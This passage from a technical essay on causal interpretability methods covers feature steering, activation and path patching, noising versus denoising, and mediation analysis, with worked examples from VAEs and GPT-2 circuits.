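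The specificity on dSprites was above 200,000, a million times higher than for the continuous models. Roy and colleagues attribute this to changes confined to extremely small regions of the image, but even a change split equally between two pixels has an entropy of 0.69 and a specificity of only 1.4. A score of 200,000 requires either that practically all the change is in a single pixel or that the output does not change at all, which the program treats as zero entropy. The second is more likely, given how many sweeps had almost no effect. In either case, the score mainly reflects the tiny constant ε.

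Roy and colleagues suggest replacing one codebook entry with another and measuring the change in the output. This swap is consistent with how the network represents information. The researcher must still choose which entries to swap in, and could draw them in proportion to how often the encoder uses them.

### Setting features in language models

Researchers must first choose which of a language model's internal variables to set. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers usually label it after reading the texts on which it is most active. To test the label, they steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, then observe what it writes.

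Choosing the strength of the intervention is a bigger problem here than in a VAE, because no KL penalty fixes the scale. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured an average activation vector length of 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A step of length 10 is therefore less than 1% of the average length in Qwen but 29% in Llama. They chose a separate range for each model, from ±10 for Llama to ±1,000 for Qwen.

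Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, scaled their interventions by setting a feature to a multiple of the largest feature activation already present. They tried to steer four models towards chosen topics on 210 open-ended prompts, and recorded how often the topic appeared and whether the text remained coherent. Success varied widely between features and models. For simple topics, sparse autoencoders did worse than the logit lens, a method that uses the model's own output weights to translate activations into scores for individual words. One likely reason is that many feature labels are wrong. Strong interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt tended to work better.

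#### Effects that change along the sweep

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a Qwen feature for which the most strongly activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning phrases in which a model says that it is only an AI. When they asked the model about its identity, 87.5% of its answers contained a disclaimer. When they strengthened the feature, the disclaimers disappeared completely at +1,000 instead of becoming more common. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent.

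A Gemma feature gave a cleaner example. At −200, the model replaced its disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text passed every coherence check. Such switches may be uncommon or hard to find. A preplanned search of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no more coherent cases, because the text had already deteriorated by the time the intervention was strong enough to change its style.

A single average over the sweep, like CES, would hide these reversals and count broken text as a strong effect. The usual automatic checks for repeated phrases and abnormal length detected no deterioration in some cases where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Researchers therefore need to report the output at each strength and a measure of its quality.

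#### Effects that change with the context

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how consistently a feature affects the output across texts. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction at the last token and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. Stability is the average cosine between the change in each text and the feature's mean change, ignoring the sign. A value of 1 means the changes all lie along one line. Duan also counted collateral changes (changes in other features at a later layer) per unit of effect on the output.

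Duan then tried to predict both measures without steering, from properties such as how much a feature's direction overlaps with those of other features. The table uses new texts to compare features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
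|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433* | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209* | 0.281 |

The predictions help, but how much they help and which property predicts best both differ between models, so a researcher would have to refit the prediction for each new model. The low stability in the two larger models is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret a feature. A cosine of about 0.2 means that the same feature changes the output in quite different ways from one text to another. CES would not show this, because it averages the size of each change and discards its direction.

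Comparisons between the models are less certain than comparisons within one model. Duan multiplied every direction by 1 in all four, so the relative size of the intervention differed between models.

#### Features that matter only together

In the example network, two variables had a larger effect together than separately. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a stronger case in Qwen, with three features related to philosophy, self-disclaimers and wonder. With any one of them suppressed at −500, Qwen could still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup, but with all three suppressed at −500, its recipes had placeholder text instead of ingredients and steps.

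Suppressing three features is also a larger disturbance than suppressing one, so they compared it with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers (9.7%) with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) with random directions. The size of the disturbance alone therefore does not explain the damage. The answers came from only six prompts, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

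In all these experiments, the researcher must choose the variable's value. Activation patching instead takes the value from a run on another input.

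## What does swapping activations between runs locate?

An activation patching experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the baseline input and record the activations.
2. Run it on the changed input and record them again.
3. Go back to one of the two inputs, overwrite one component with its activation from the other run, recompute everything downstream and score the output.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a component's effect as the difference in the output measure between the normal run and the patched run. To compare components across inputs, researchers often convert this into a recovery score:

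recovery = (patched output − baseline output) / (changed output − baseline output)

In the example network, copying z1 from the run with a = 1 into the run with a = 0 raises y from 0 to 2. The total effect is 4, so the recovery is 0.5. Copying z2 gives a recovery of 0.25, and copying z4 gives 0. Copying z3 also gives 0 because it has the same value in both runs, even though it had the largest effect at level 2. A variable has nonzero recovery only if it both responds to the input and influences the output.

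Barez and colleagues warn that the recovery score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the total effect is close to 0. Suppose y = 2·z1 − z2 and both variables switch from 0 to 1. The total effect is 1, so z1 has a recovery of 2 and z2 a recovery of −1. Both scores are correct, and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 would hide that the two variables have opposing effects on y.

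### Noising and denoising

The third run can start from either input. In denoising, the researcher copies a changed-input activation into the baseline run and measures how much of the effect appears. In noising, the researcher copies a baseline activation into the changed-input run and measures how much of the effect disappears.

The two can disagree completely. In the table below, z1 and z2 both switch from 0 to 1, and the researcher patches only z1.

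| Output | Total effect | Effect that appears (denoising) | Effect that disappears (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(z1, z2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y = min(z1, z2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Example network | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With the maximum, either variable alone can produce the output. Denoising z1 therefore raises y to 1, but noising z1 changes nothing because z2 is still 1. With the minimum, the output needs both variables, so noising either one removes the effect and denoising just one changes nothing. In the first two rows, the results for z2 are the same as for z1, so a researcher who used only noising on the first network would conclude that neither variable matters.

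*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point with logic gates. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, and denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a widely used review, links noising to OR gates instead, but the first row of the table contradicts this.

Researchers often describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, which is accurate only when the rest of the network is held in a particular state. In the first row, for example, z1 becomes necessary only once z2 loses its changed value. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels its noising and denoising modes as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and uses noising by default.

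Patching z1 and z2 together would reveal the redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly, with 100 components forming 4,950 pairs. Patching in both directions only doubles the number of patching runs, and a large gap between the two results shows which components depend on others.

The names can also cause confusion because they depend on how the inputs are labeled. Most papers call one input "clean" and the other "corrupted", and define denoising as copying activations from the clean run to the corrupted run. Here, the changed input plays the clean role. Swapping the labels would give the same experiment a different name, so a report of a patching result should state which run supplied the activation and which received it.

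### Choosing the replacement value

Instead of using a second input, some researchers overwrite the component with zero, its average over a dataset, or random noise. These replacements measure different things. Suppose a component has the activation h = 10 + 2a and the output is y = h. When a = 1, h is 12.

| Replacement for h | New value | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the run with a = 0 | 10 | 2 |
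| Average of the two runs | 11 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 12 |
| Noise | varies | varies |

Only the first row gives the effect of a. Replacing h with zero also removes the constant 10, which does not depend on a. A component that shifts the output by the same amount on every input would look important under zero replacement, even though it does not help distinguish one input from another.

Zero and the average may also be values the network never computes. In the earlier example of an angle stored as a point on a circle, both replacements move the point to the centre, which corresponds to no angle. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this objection as a reason to take replacements from other inputs. *reward-lens* recommends zero only when no suitable second input is available. An activation from another input is one the component really produces, but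 combining it with the rest of the run may still put the network in an off-distribution state.

The second input need not be matched to the first. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) also consider drawing it at random from the dataset. The patch then changes everything that differs between the two inputs, such as topic, length and grammar, so it is better suited to finding components that matter for a task as a whole. A pair that differs in only one factor isolates that factor, within the limits of any level 1 pair.

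### Patching a whole layer transfers the whole effect

In a sequential network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. For an encoder with three hidden layers:

h1 = f1(x), h2 = f2(h1), h3 = f3(h2), μ = f4(h3)

Suppose a researcher runs the encoder on the baseline input x and replaces all of h2 with its value from the changed input x̃. The remaining layers then compute:

f4(f3(h2(x̃))) = μ(x̃)

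This is exactly the code that the changed input produces, because f3 and f4 receive exactly what they received in that run. Nothing from x can reach them by another route. The argument works for h1 and h3 too, so for every layer:

patching effect = ‖μ(x̃) − μ(x)‖

Noising works the same way in reverse. If the researcher runs the encoder on x̃ and restores one whole layer to its baseline activations, the code becomes μ(x) and the entire effect disappears. The proof holds for any functions, however nonlinear, as long as the patch covers the full layer and no connection skips it.

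This explains two results from the tabular study, in which Roy and colleagues patched whole layers of sequential encoders. At level 3, the patching effect was almost the same for all three layers, on every dataset and architecture. At level 4, the mediation ratio (the fraction of the total effect that disappears when a layer keeps its baseline activations) was close to 1.0 throughout. They correctly attribute both patterns to the sequential structure, but the theorem is stricter than their explanation, and three of their further interpretations are inconsistent with it.

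They report a slight upward trend across layers on dSprites and suggest that larger inputs lead to more nonlinear compression in each layer. Nonlinearity can't produce a trend, because the patching effect is the same at every layer whatever functions the layers compute. If the trend is more than rounding error, it probably comes from using different input pairs for different layers or from a patch that misses part of a layer.

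They also count how often a mediation ratio falls outside the range from 0 to 1, find no such cases, and conclude that the encoder behaves almost linearly. A strongly nonlinear sequential encoder would give the same count, since all its ratios would also be exactly 1.

The flat profile is lowest for the β-VAE and highest for the standard VAE and DIP-VAE-II, a variant that penalises correlations between latent variables. Roy and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation of their ranking by causal effect strength. By the formula above, the profile's height is the distance between the codes of two inputs. The calibrated CES also grows with the spread of the codes, because that spread usually sets the width of the sweep, so the two measures agree partly by construction.

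### Differences between successive layers

To separate each layer's own part from the processing that follows it, Roy and colleagues define a direct contribution. With C(l) for the effect of patching layer l, it is:

direct(l) = C(l) − C(l+1)

They set C to 0 after the last layer and prove that the direct contributions add up to C of the first layer. They present this as an exact decomposition for sequential networks.

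The sum is correct, but its proof uses no property of the network, so it would be correct for any numbers. Suppose the three patching effects were 7, −2 and 40. The direct contributions would be 9, −42 and 40, which add up to 7. Each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first value remains.

For a real sequential encoder, the patching effects are equal, for example 5, 5 and 5, so the direct contributions are 0, 0 and 5. The whole effect is assigned to the last layer because the definition switches to 0 there. This would happen in every sequential encoder, trained or untrained, so the direct contribution doesn't locate any computation.

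The terms also cancel in networks with skip connections, so the contributions sum exactly and the remainder is always 0. Roy and colleagues instead claim that these networks would have a nonzero remainder, which would measure the strength of the other pathways.

### Three convolutional layers that should score 1

In the image study, the three encoder layers of a β-VAE trained on dSprites had mediation strengths of 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001 for the factor "shape". The study concluded that the first two layers encode most of the information about the factors and that the third only refines it.

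In the tabular study, Roy and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of encoder. They suggest that the spatial structure of the image study's convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, lets some information flow non-sequentially. But a convolution only limits which neurons in the previous layer a neuron can take input from, and adds no route around that layer. The image encoder is sequential, so whole-layer patching must give 1, 1 and 1.

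The numbers must therefore come from partial patching or from a different definition of mediation. The first version of the study, Roy (2025), in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, defines the mediated effect as the result of taking one component's activations from the changed input "while keeping all other activations from the original input". There are at least three ways to carry this out:

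- **The later layers recompute.** Each whole layer then scores 1.
- **The later layers also keep their baseline activations.** The change can't get past the next layer, so the first two layers score 0. Only the third, which feeds the code directly, scores 1. The reported pattern runs the other way.
- **The program patches one channel at a time and averages the results.** A channel is the output of one convolutional filter. The image study describes the step from the third layer to the code as linear, so the separate channel effects must add up to the total. With 128 channels, as in the first version, their average size can't be less than 1/128 of the total, or about 0.008. The reported value is 0.001.

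The score may not be a fraction of the total effect, which would explain the numbers. Elsewhere in the image study, a column labelled "mediation" contains values from 191 to 588, which are clearly not fractions.

The first version also reported different results for the same architecture and factor:

| β-VAE, shape | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.357 | 0.501 | 0.613 |
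| Expanded version | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| Whole-layer patching | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, Roy concluded that the β-VAE relies heavily on its later layers, which is the opposite of the later conclusion. If the score measures whole-layer mediation, it equals 1 for any weights, so retraining can't explain the difference. The written definition doesn't determine which calculation produced either set of numbers, and finding out would require the code that ran the experiments. Until that is settled, neither set can be used as evidence about where a VAE processes shape.

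The theorem is useful for testing patching software. A researcher can patch a whole layer of a sequential network and check that the recovery is 1. Any other result points to an error in the program or a route that the researcher overlooked. To learn something about the network itself, the researcher can patch only part of a layer, such as a neuron, a channel or a subspace, and leave the rest at its original values.

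### What skip connections change

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer unchanged. Most language models have one around every layer. The layers read from and add to a running total called the residual stream.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a small network of this type as an illustration. With two layer functions f0 and f1, it computes:

A = f0(x) + x, y = f1(A) + A

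Let f0 double its input and f1 triple it. When x changes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 12. Denoising gives:

| Patched component | Change in y | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Output of f0 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Output of f1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| The sum A | 12 | 1 |

The two layers now have different scores because each can be bypassed. Patching the sum A still transfers everything, since every route from x to y passes through it. As in the whole-layer result, patching any set of components that together block every route gives a recovery of 1. In a language model, the residual stream after a given layer, taken at all word positions, is such a set. Patching it gives the same recovery at every layer, whereas patching a single position or attention head can give different recoveries.

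The scores of f0 and f1 add up to 17, more than the total effect of 12, because some of the effect passes through both layers and counts twice. Direct contributions, as defined in the tabular study, would be 8 − 9 = −1 for f0 and 9 for f1. They necessarily sum to 8, but f0's contribution is negative even though f0 carries two thirds of the effect.

### Patching one path

Writing out the formula for y separates the routes:

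y = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. In path patching, the researcher gives one copy the changed value and leaves the other three at the baseline. The path through both layers contributes 6, the path through f1 alone 3, the path through f0 alone 2, and the direct path 1. These contributions add up to 12 because both functions are linear here. In a nonlinear network, the contribution of one path can depend on the values on the other paths.

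*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. To test whether one attention head, the sender, directly influences a later one, the receiver, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Record the activations for both inputs.
2. Run the original input with the sender's activation from the other input, while all other attention heads keep their original values. Save the input that the receiver would have got.
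3. Run the original input again, give the receiver the saved value, let everything after it recompute, and score the output.

The second step blocks routes through other attention heads but not through the model's feedforward layers, which recompute their outputs. A "direct" effect in this method may therefore still pass through those layers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test a well-known explanation of how models continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". According to the explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, then attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there.

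The test used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and 100,000 text samples. An induction head has three inputs: the query is what it looks for, the keys are what it compares the query with, and the values are what it copies. For each input, the test kept only the paths that the explanation requires and computed all other paths into the induction heads on a random text. A score of 100% means that the model's loss on every token stayed the same, and 0% means that the explanation did no better than assuming the induction heads do nothing.

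| Input to the induction heads | Simple explanation | With extra paths from the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The simple explanation assumed that the queries and values come straight from the tokens. Allowing first-layer heads to pass on information about the same tokens considerably improved the scores for both. The score for the keys hardly improved, which suggested that the induction heads also use text from more than one token back. Even the refined explanation accounted for less than half of the behaviour when its claims about queries, keys and values were tested together. Patching whole induction heads would have confirmed that they matter without revealing these gaps.

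### Estimating effects from gradients

The computation needed for path patching grows quickly, because a network with n skip connections in a row has 2^n paths. GPT-2 small has 24 skip connections, which gives about 16.8 million paths. Researchers therefore often test single connections, or edges, between components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* presents an algorithm, ACDC, that starts at the output and works backwards, removing each edge whose replacement barely changes the result. ACDC still needs a separate run for every edge, and the order in which it tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. For example, if y = max(z1, z2), it can remove whichever variable it tests first and must then keep the other.

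Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the slope of the output measure with respect to an activation by the difference between the two recorded activations:

estimated effect = slope × (changed activation − baseline activation)

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to do this for a whole network. The forward passes record the activations, and the backward pass computes all the slopes at once.

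The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose z changes from 0 to 1 and the output is y = 10·ReLU(z − 0.9), which stays at 0 until z passes 0.9. The true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 if it uses the slope at the baseline, which is 0, and 10 if it uses the slope at the changed input, which is 10.

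Later versions average the slope over several points between the two runs. In this example, the slope is 0 for nine tenths of the way and 10 for the rest, so with enough points the average approaches the correct value of 1. Each additional point requires another backward pass.

Interactions cause a separate problem, which is that the scores of individual components may not add up to their joint effect. In the example network, the slopes at a = 1 give estimates of 3 for z1 and 2 for z2. Both match what noising would measure, but their sum is 5 and the total effect is 4. To measure the joint effect of several high-scoring components, a researcher has to patch them at the same time.

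Barez and colleagues recommend comparing estimated scores with measured intervention effects over many inputs. Researchers often use gradients to rank components and patch only the highest-ranked ones. This catches overestimates, but a component with an estimate of 0 is never patched, so the comparison should also include a random sample of low-scoring components.

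## How much of an effect passes through one component?

In the example network, denoising z1 changes the output by 2 and noising it changes the output by 3, out of a total effect of 4. So z1 carries either half or three quarters of the effect, depending on the state of its bypass (every route from input to output that does not go through z1). Mediation analysis, the fourth level, defines each of these quantities separately.

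### Four runs define every effect

Let Y(i, M(j)) be the output when the network receives input i and the mediator M has the value it would take on input j, where 0 is the baseline input and 1 is the changed input. Y(0) and Y(1) are the outputs of ordinary runs, where i = j. The other two outputs come from patched runs, Y(0, M(1)) from denoising and Y(1, M(0)) from noising. For z1, the four outputs are Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 4, Y(0, M(1)) = 2 and Y(1, M(0)) = 1.

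| Effect | Formula | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1) − Y(0) | 4 | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | 2 | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1) − Y(1, M(0)) | 3 | 2 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | 1 | 2 |
| Total direct effect | Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) | 2 | 3 |
| Mediated interaction | total indirect − pure indirect | 1 | 1 |

*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) gives two exact ways to divide the total effect. One adds the total indirect effect to the pure direct effect, and the other adds the pure indirect effect to the total direct effect. For z1 in the example network, these sums are 3 + 1 and 2 + 2. They differ only in whether the mediated interaction counts as part of the indirect or the direct effect. Listing it separately gives a pure indirect effect of 2, a pure direct effect of 1 and an interaction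 of 1. The interaction is the product z1·z2, which neither z1 nor its bypass can produce alone.

The interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug's total effect is not.

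Robins and Greenland defined the pure direct and total indirect effects in 1992. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition of the pure direct effect but called it "natural". Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for the total indirect effect. The words "pure" and "total" avoid this ambiguity.

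Reversing the direction of the change also swaps the pure and total indirect effects and flips their signs. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. By the same algebra, the pure indirect effect of going from 1 to 0 is minus the total indirect effect of going from 0 to 1. For z1, the reverse change has a pure indirect effect of −3 and a total indirect effect of −2.

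The interaction is +1 in both directions, but it means something different in each. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret a positive interaction as evidence that the rest of the model amplifies the component. This is correct from 0 to 1, where the effect of z1 grows from 2 to 3. In the reverse direction, the effect shrinks in magnitude from 3 to 2. Readers can therefore interpret the sign of an interaction only if the researcher states which input is the baseline and whether the component raises or lowers the output.

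#### Holding the mediator at a chosen value

A researcher can also fix the mediator at some value m and change only the input. The resulting change in the output, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), is the controlled direct effect. For z1, this effect is 1 at m = 0 and 2 at m = 1.

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without the treatment. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the patient is made to take aspirin both with and without the treatment. A researcher who replaces a component with zero or a dataset average on both inputs measures a controlled direct effect.

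*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which splits the pure direct effect into the controlled direct effect and a reference interaction that corrects for the choice of m. For z1 at m = 1, the controlled direct effect is 2 and the reference interaction is −1, so the pure direct effect is 1.

There is no controlled indirect effect. We can block the indirect route by fixing the mediator, but we cannot block the direct route the same way, because in the simplest diagram it is a single arrow with no variable on it to fix.

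### Why studies of people need untestable assumptions

The patched quantity Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of a treated patient whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment, so it combines two mutually exclusive situations.

Suppose half of all patients would take aspirin if they did not get a drug. Among patients on the drug, half recover if a doctor gives them aspirin and half recover if the doctor forbids it. Two very different populations fit these results:

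- In the first, the patients who would take aspirin anyway are exactly those who need it to recover on the drug, and the others recover only without it. If everyone got the drug but kept their untreated aspirin habit, everyone would recover.
- In the second, the match is reversed, and under the same policy nobody would recover.

Randomised experiments on the drug and on aspirin would give identical results in both populations, yet the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 100% in one and 0% in the other. The experiments don't measure how each patient's aspirin habit without the drug relates to that patient's response under treatment.

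Researchers usually fill this gap by assuming cross-world independence, which means that among patients with the same measured characteristics, the mediator's value without treatment is unrelated to the outcome with treatment. In the example, this assumption gives 50%. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the assumption as necessary for combining the results of the two experiments. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reports the main criticism, that researchers cannot verify it even by experiment. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical case in which it fails even though the treatment affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome. One alternative they review is to report only the range of values that fit the data, but in the example that range is 0% to 100%.

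Another approach splits the treatment into two parts, one acting on the mediator and the other acting directly on the outcome. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* explains that these separable effects need no cross-world assumption but require a treatment that researchers could split in this way. Researchers can do this in a neural network with path patching, which gives one copy of the input to the mediator's route and another to the route that bypasses it.

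For a network, Y(1, M(0)) is the output of a noising run. This requires no independence assumption, because the run that supplies the mediator's value and the run that receives it use the same network and the same pair of inputs.

If a network samples random numbers, a patch can appear to have an effect even when both runs use the same input. Suppose the network draws ε, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and both the mediator and the bypass equal ε. The output is their product, which is always 1. If a researcher copies the mediator from a second run with a fresh ε, the output averages 0, so the patch seems to lower it by 1. Researchers can prevent this by using the same ε in all four runs or by replacing the random draw with its mean, as Roy and colleagues do with the latent code.

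### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models, measuring pure direct and pure indirect effects as proportional changes in the ratio of pronoun probabilities. In the example with "nurse" and "man", the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 92.6.

The neuron experiments used 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The attention head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming" as the next words. The changed input replaced "she" with "he".

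A few heads accounted for most of the effect that passed through attention. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads together had as large an effect as patching all 144. A version of the model with random weights did not show this pattern, so the pattern is a result of training.

For neurons, the separate effects added up to far less than the joint effect. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but part of this gap may come from the output measure. If many neurons each multiply the ratio by a factor slightly above 1, their separate proportional effects add up to roughly the logarithm of the combined factor. The last column of the table shows what that sum would be.

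| Model | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 130.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 116.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.9 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.2 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

The reported sums are close enough to the last column that independent multiplicative effects could explain most of the gap. The comparison is rough because the published values are averages over sentences with very different ratios. A researcher could test this explanation by measuring the logarithm of the ratio, since independent factors add up on that scale. Vig and colleagues repeated their maps of indirect effects with three other measures and found similar patterns in which components matter, but this doesn't establish whether the components' effects add up.

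Patching every neuron at the profession word blocks all routes from that word to the output, so the joint effect must equal the total effect. This means the joint effect is also not a finding about neurons in particular.

For attention heads, by contrast, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The direct and indirect effects also added up to approximately the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in such a nonlinear model. They showed that this sum is exact if the pure and total indirect effects are equal, that is, if there is no mediated interaction. When they compared these two indirect effects across heads and sentences, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the two agreed on average, with considerable scatter in individual cases.

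### When the interaction is large

Mueller and colleagues present the indirect effect as the measure of a component's causal influence, so it matters whether its pure and total versions usually agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that they often differ in language models. Skip connections let signals bypass every component, so denoising measures the pure indirect effect, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction. Most published scores include the interaction because noising is the usual choice.

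They also derive a formula for its size:

interaction = δM · H · δB

Here δM is the change in the mediator's output from the baseline to the changed input, and δB is the corresponding change in the bypass. H is the average curvature of the output measure, a matrix of second derivatives. In the example network, both z1 and z2 change by 1 and the curvature linking them is 1, so the interaction is 1.

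The formula follows from comparing the output's slope along δM at two values of the bypass. The pure indirect effect is the change in output when the mediator moves by δM and the bypass stays at its baseline value. The total indirect effect is the change in output for the same move with the bypass at its changed value. Their difference measures how much the slope along δM changes when the bypass moves by δB, and a second derivative describes this change.

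The interaction is therefore zero if the input change does not affect the mediator, if it does not affect the bypass, or if the contributions of the two to the output add up. If the curvature is constant, halving the changes in both the mediator and the bypass reduces the interaction to a quarter and the linear part of each effect to half. Pure and total effects should thus agree more closely when the two inputs produce similar activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the formula by gradually moving the activations of six heads from one value to the other, and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

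#### How much the rankings differ

They then ranked all attention heads by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means noising and denoising rank the heads in the same order. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
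| Name identification | The same names, swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word | 0.603 |
| Comparing years | The last two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| Name identification | Different names, none repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models the agreement was sometimes much worse, at 0.15 for name identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for comparing years in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are in meaning. Similarity of wording predicts the pattern poorly, because the prompts about years differ in only two digits and still give a correlation of 0.513. The formula depends on distances between activations and on curvature, both of which a researcher has to measure in the model.

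Rank correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement, because it gives every head equal weight and heads with effects near zero can swap ranks after tiny changes in their scores. A researcher has to look at individual scores to find out whether the disagreement affects important heads.

A method that ignores interaction can do well on artificial test models and still fail on a trained one. Tracr is a program that compiles a known algorithm into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that researchers can check whether a method finds the right components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any mediator in 99 of 129 models compiled this way.

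### One circuit, two rankings

Their main case study is the name-identification circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* described in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once. The published circuit has 26 attention heads, including:

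- **name movers**, which copy the correct name to the output, and **backup name movers**, some of which take over when the name movers are missing;
- **negative name movers**, which lower the correct name's score;
- **duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads**, which detect that a name occurs twice;
- **S-inhibition heads**, which use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

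The output measure was the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts. The baseline prompt in each pair had the same sentence structure but different names and no repeated name. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9. The ranks run from 1 for the most positive effect to 144 for the most negative.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Rank, pure | Rank, total |
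|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Denoising L9H9 raises the score difference by 2.575, more than any other head, but noising it lowers the difference by only 0.294. L9H6 has the second-largest pure effect, but returning it to its baseline activation in the run on the changed input improves the model's answer, so a researcher who used only noising would classify this name mover as harmful.

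L8H6 and L5H5 show the opposite pattern. Copying either one into the baseline run has almost no effect, because that run lacks the activity in other heads that they work with. The other heads are active in the run on the changed input, and removing L8H6 or L5H5 there does considerable damage.

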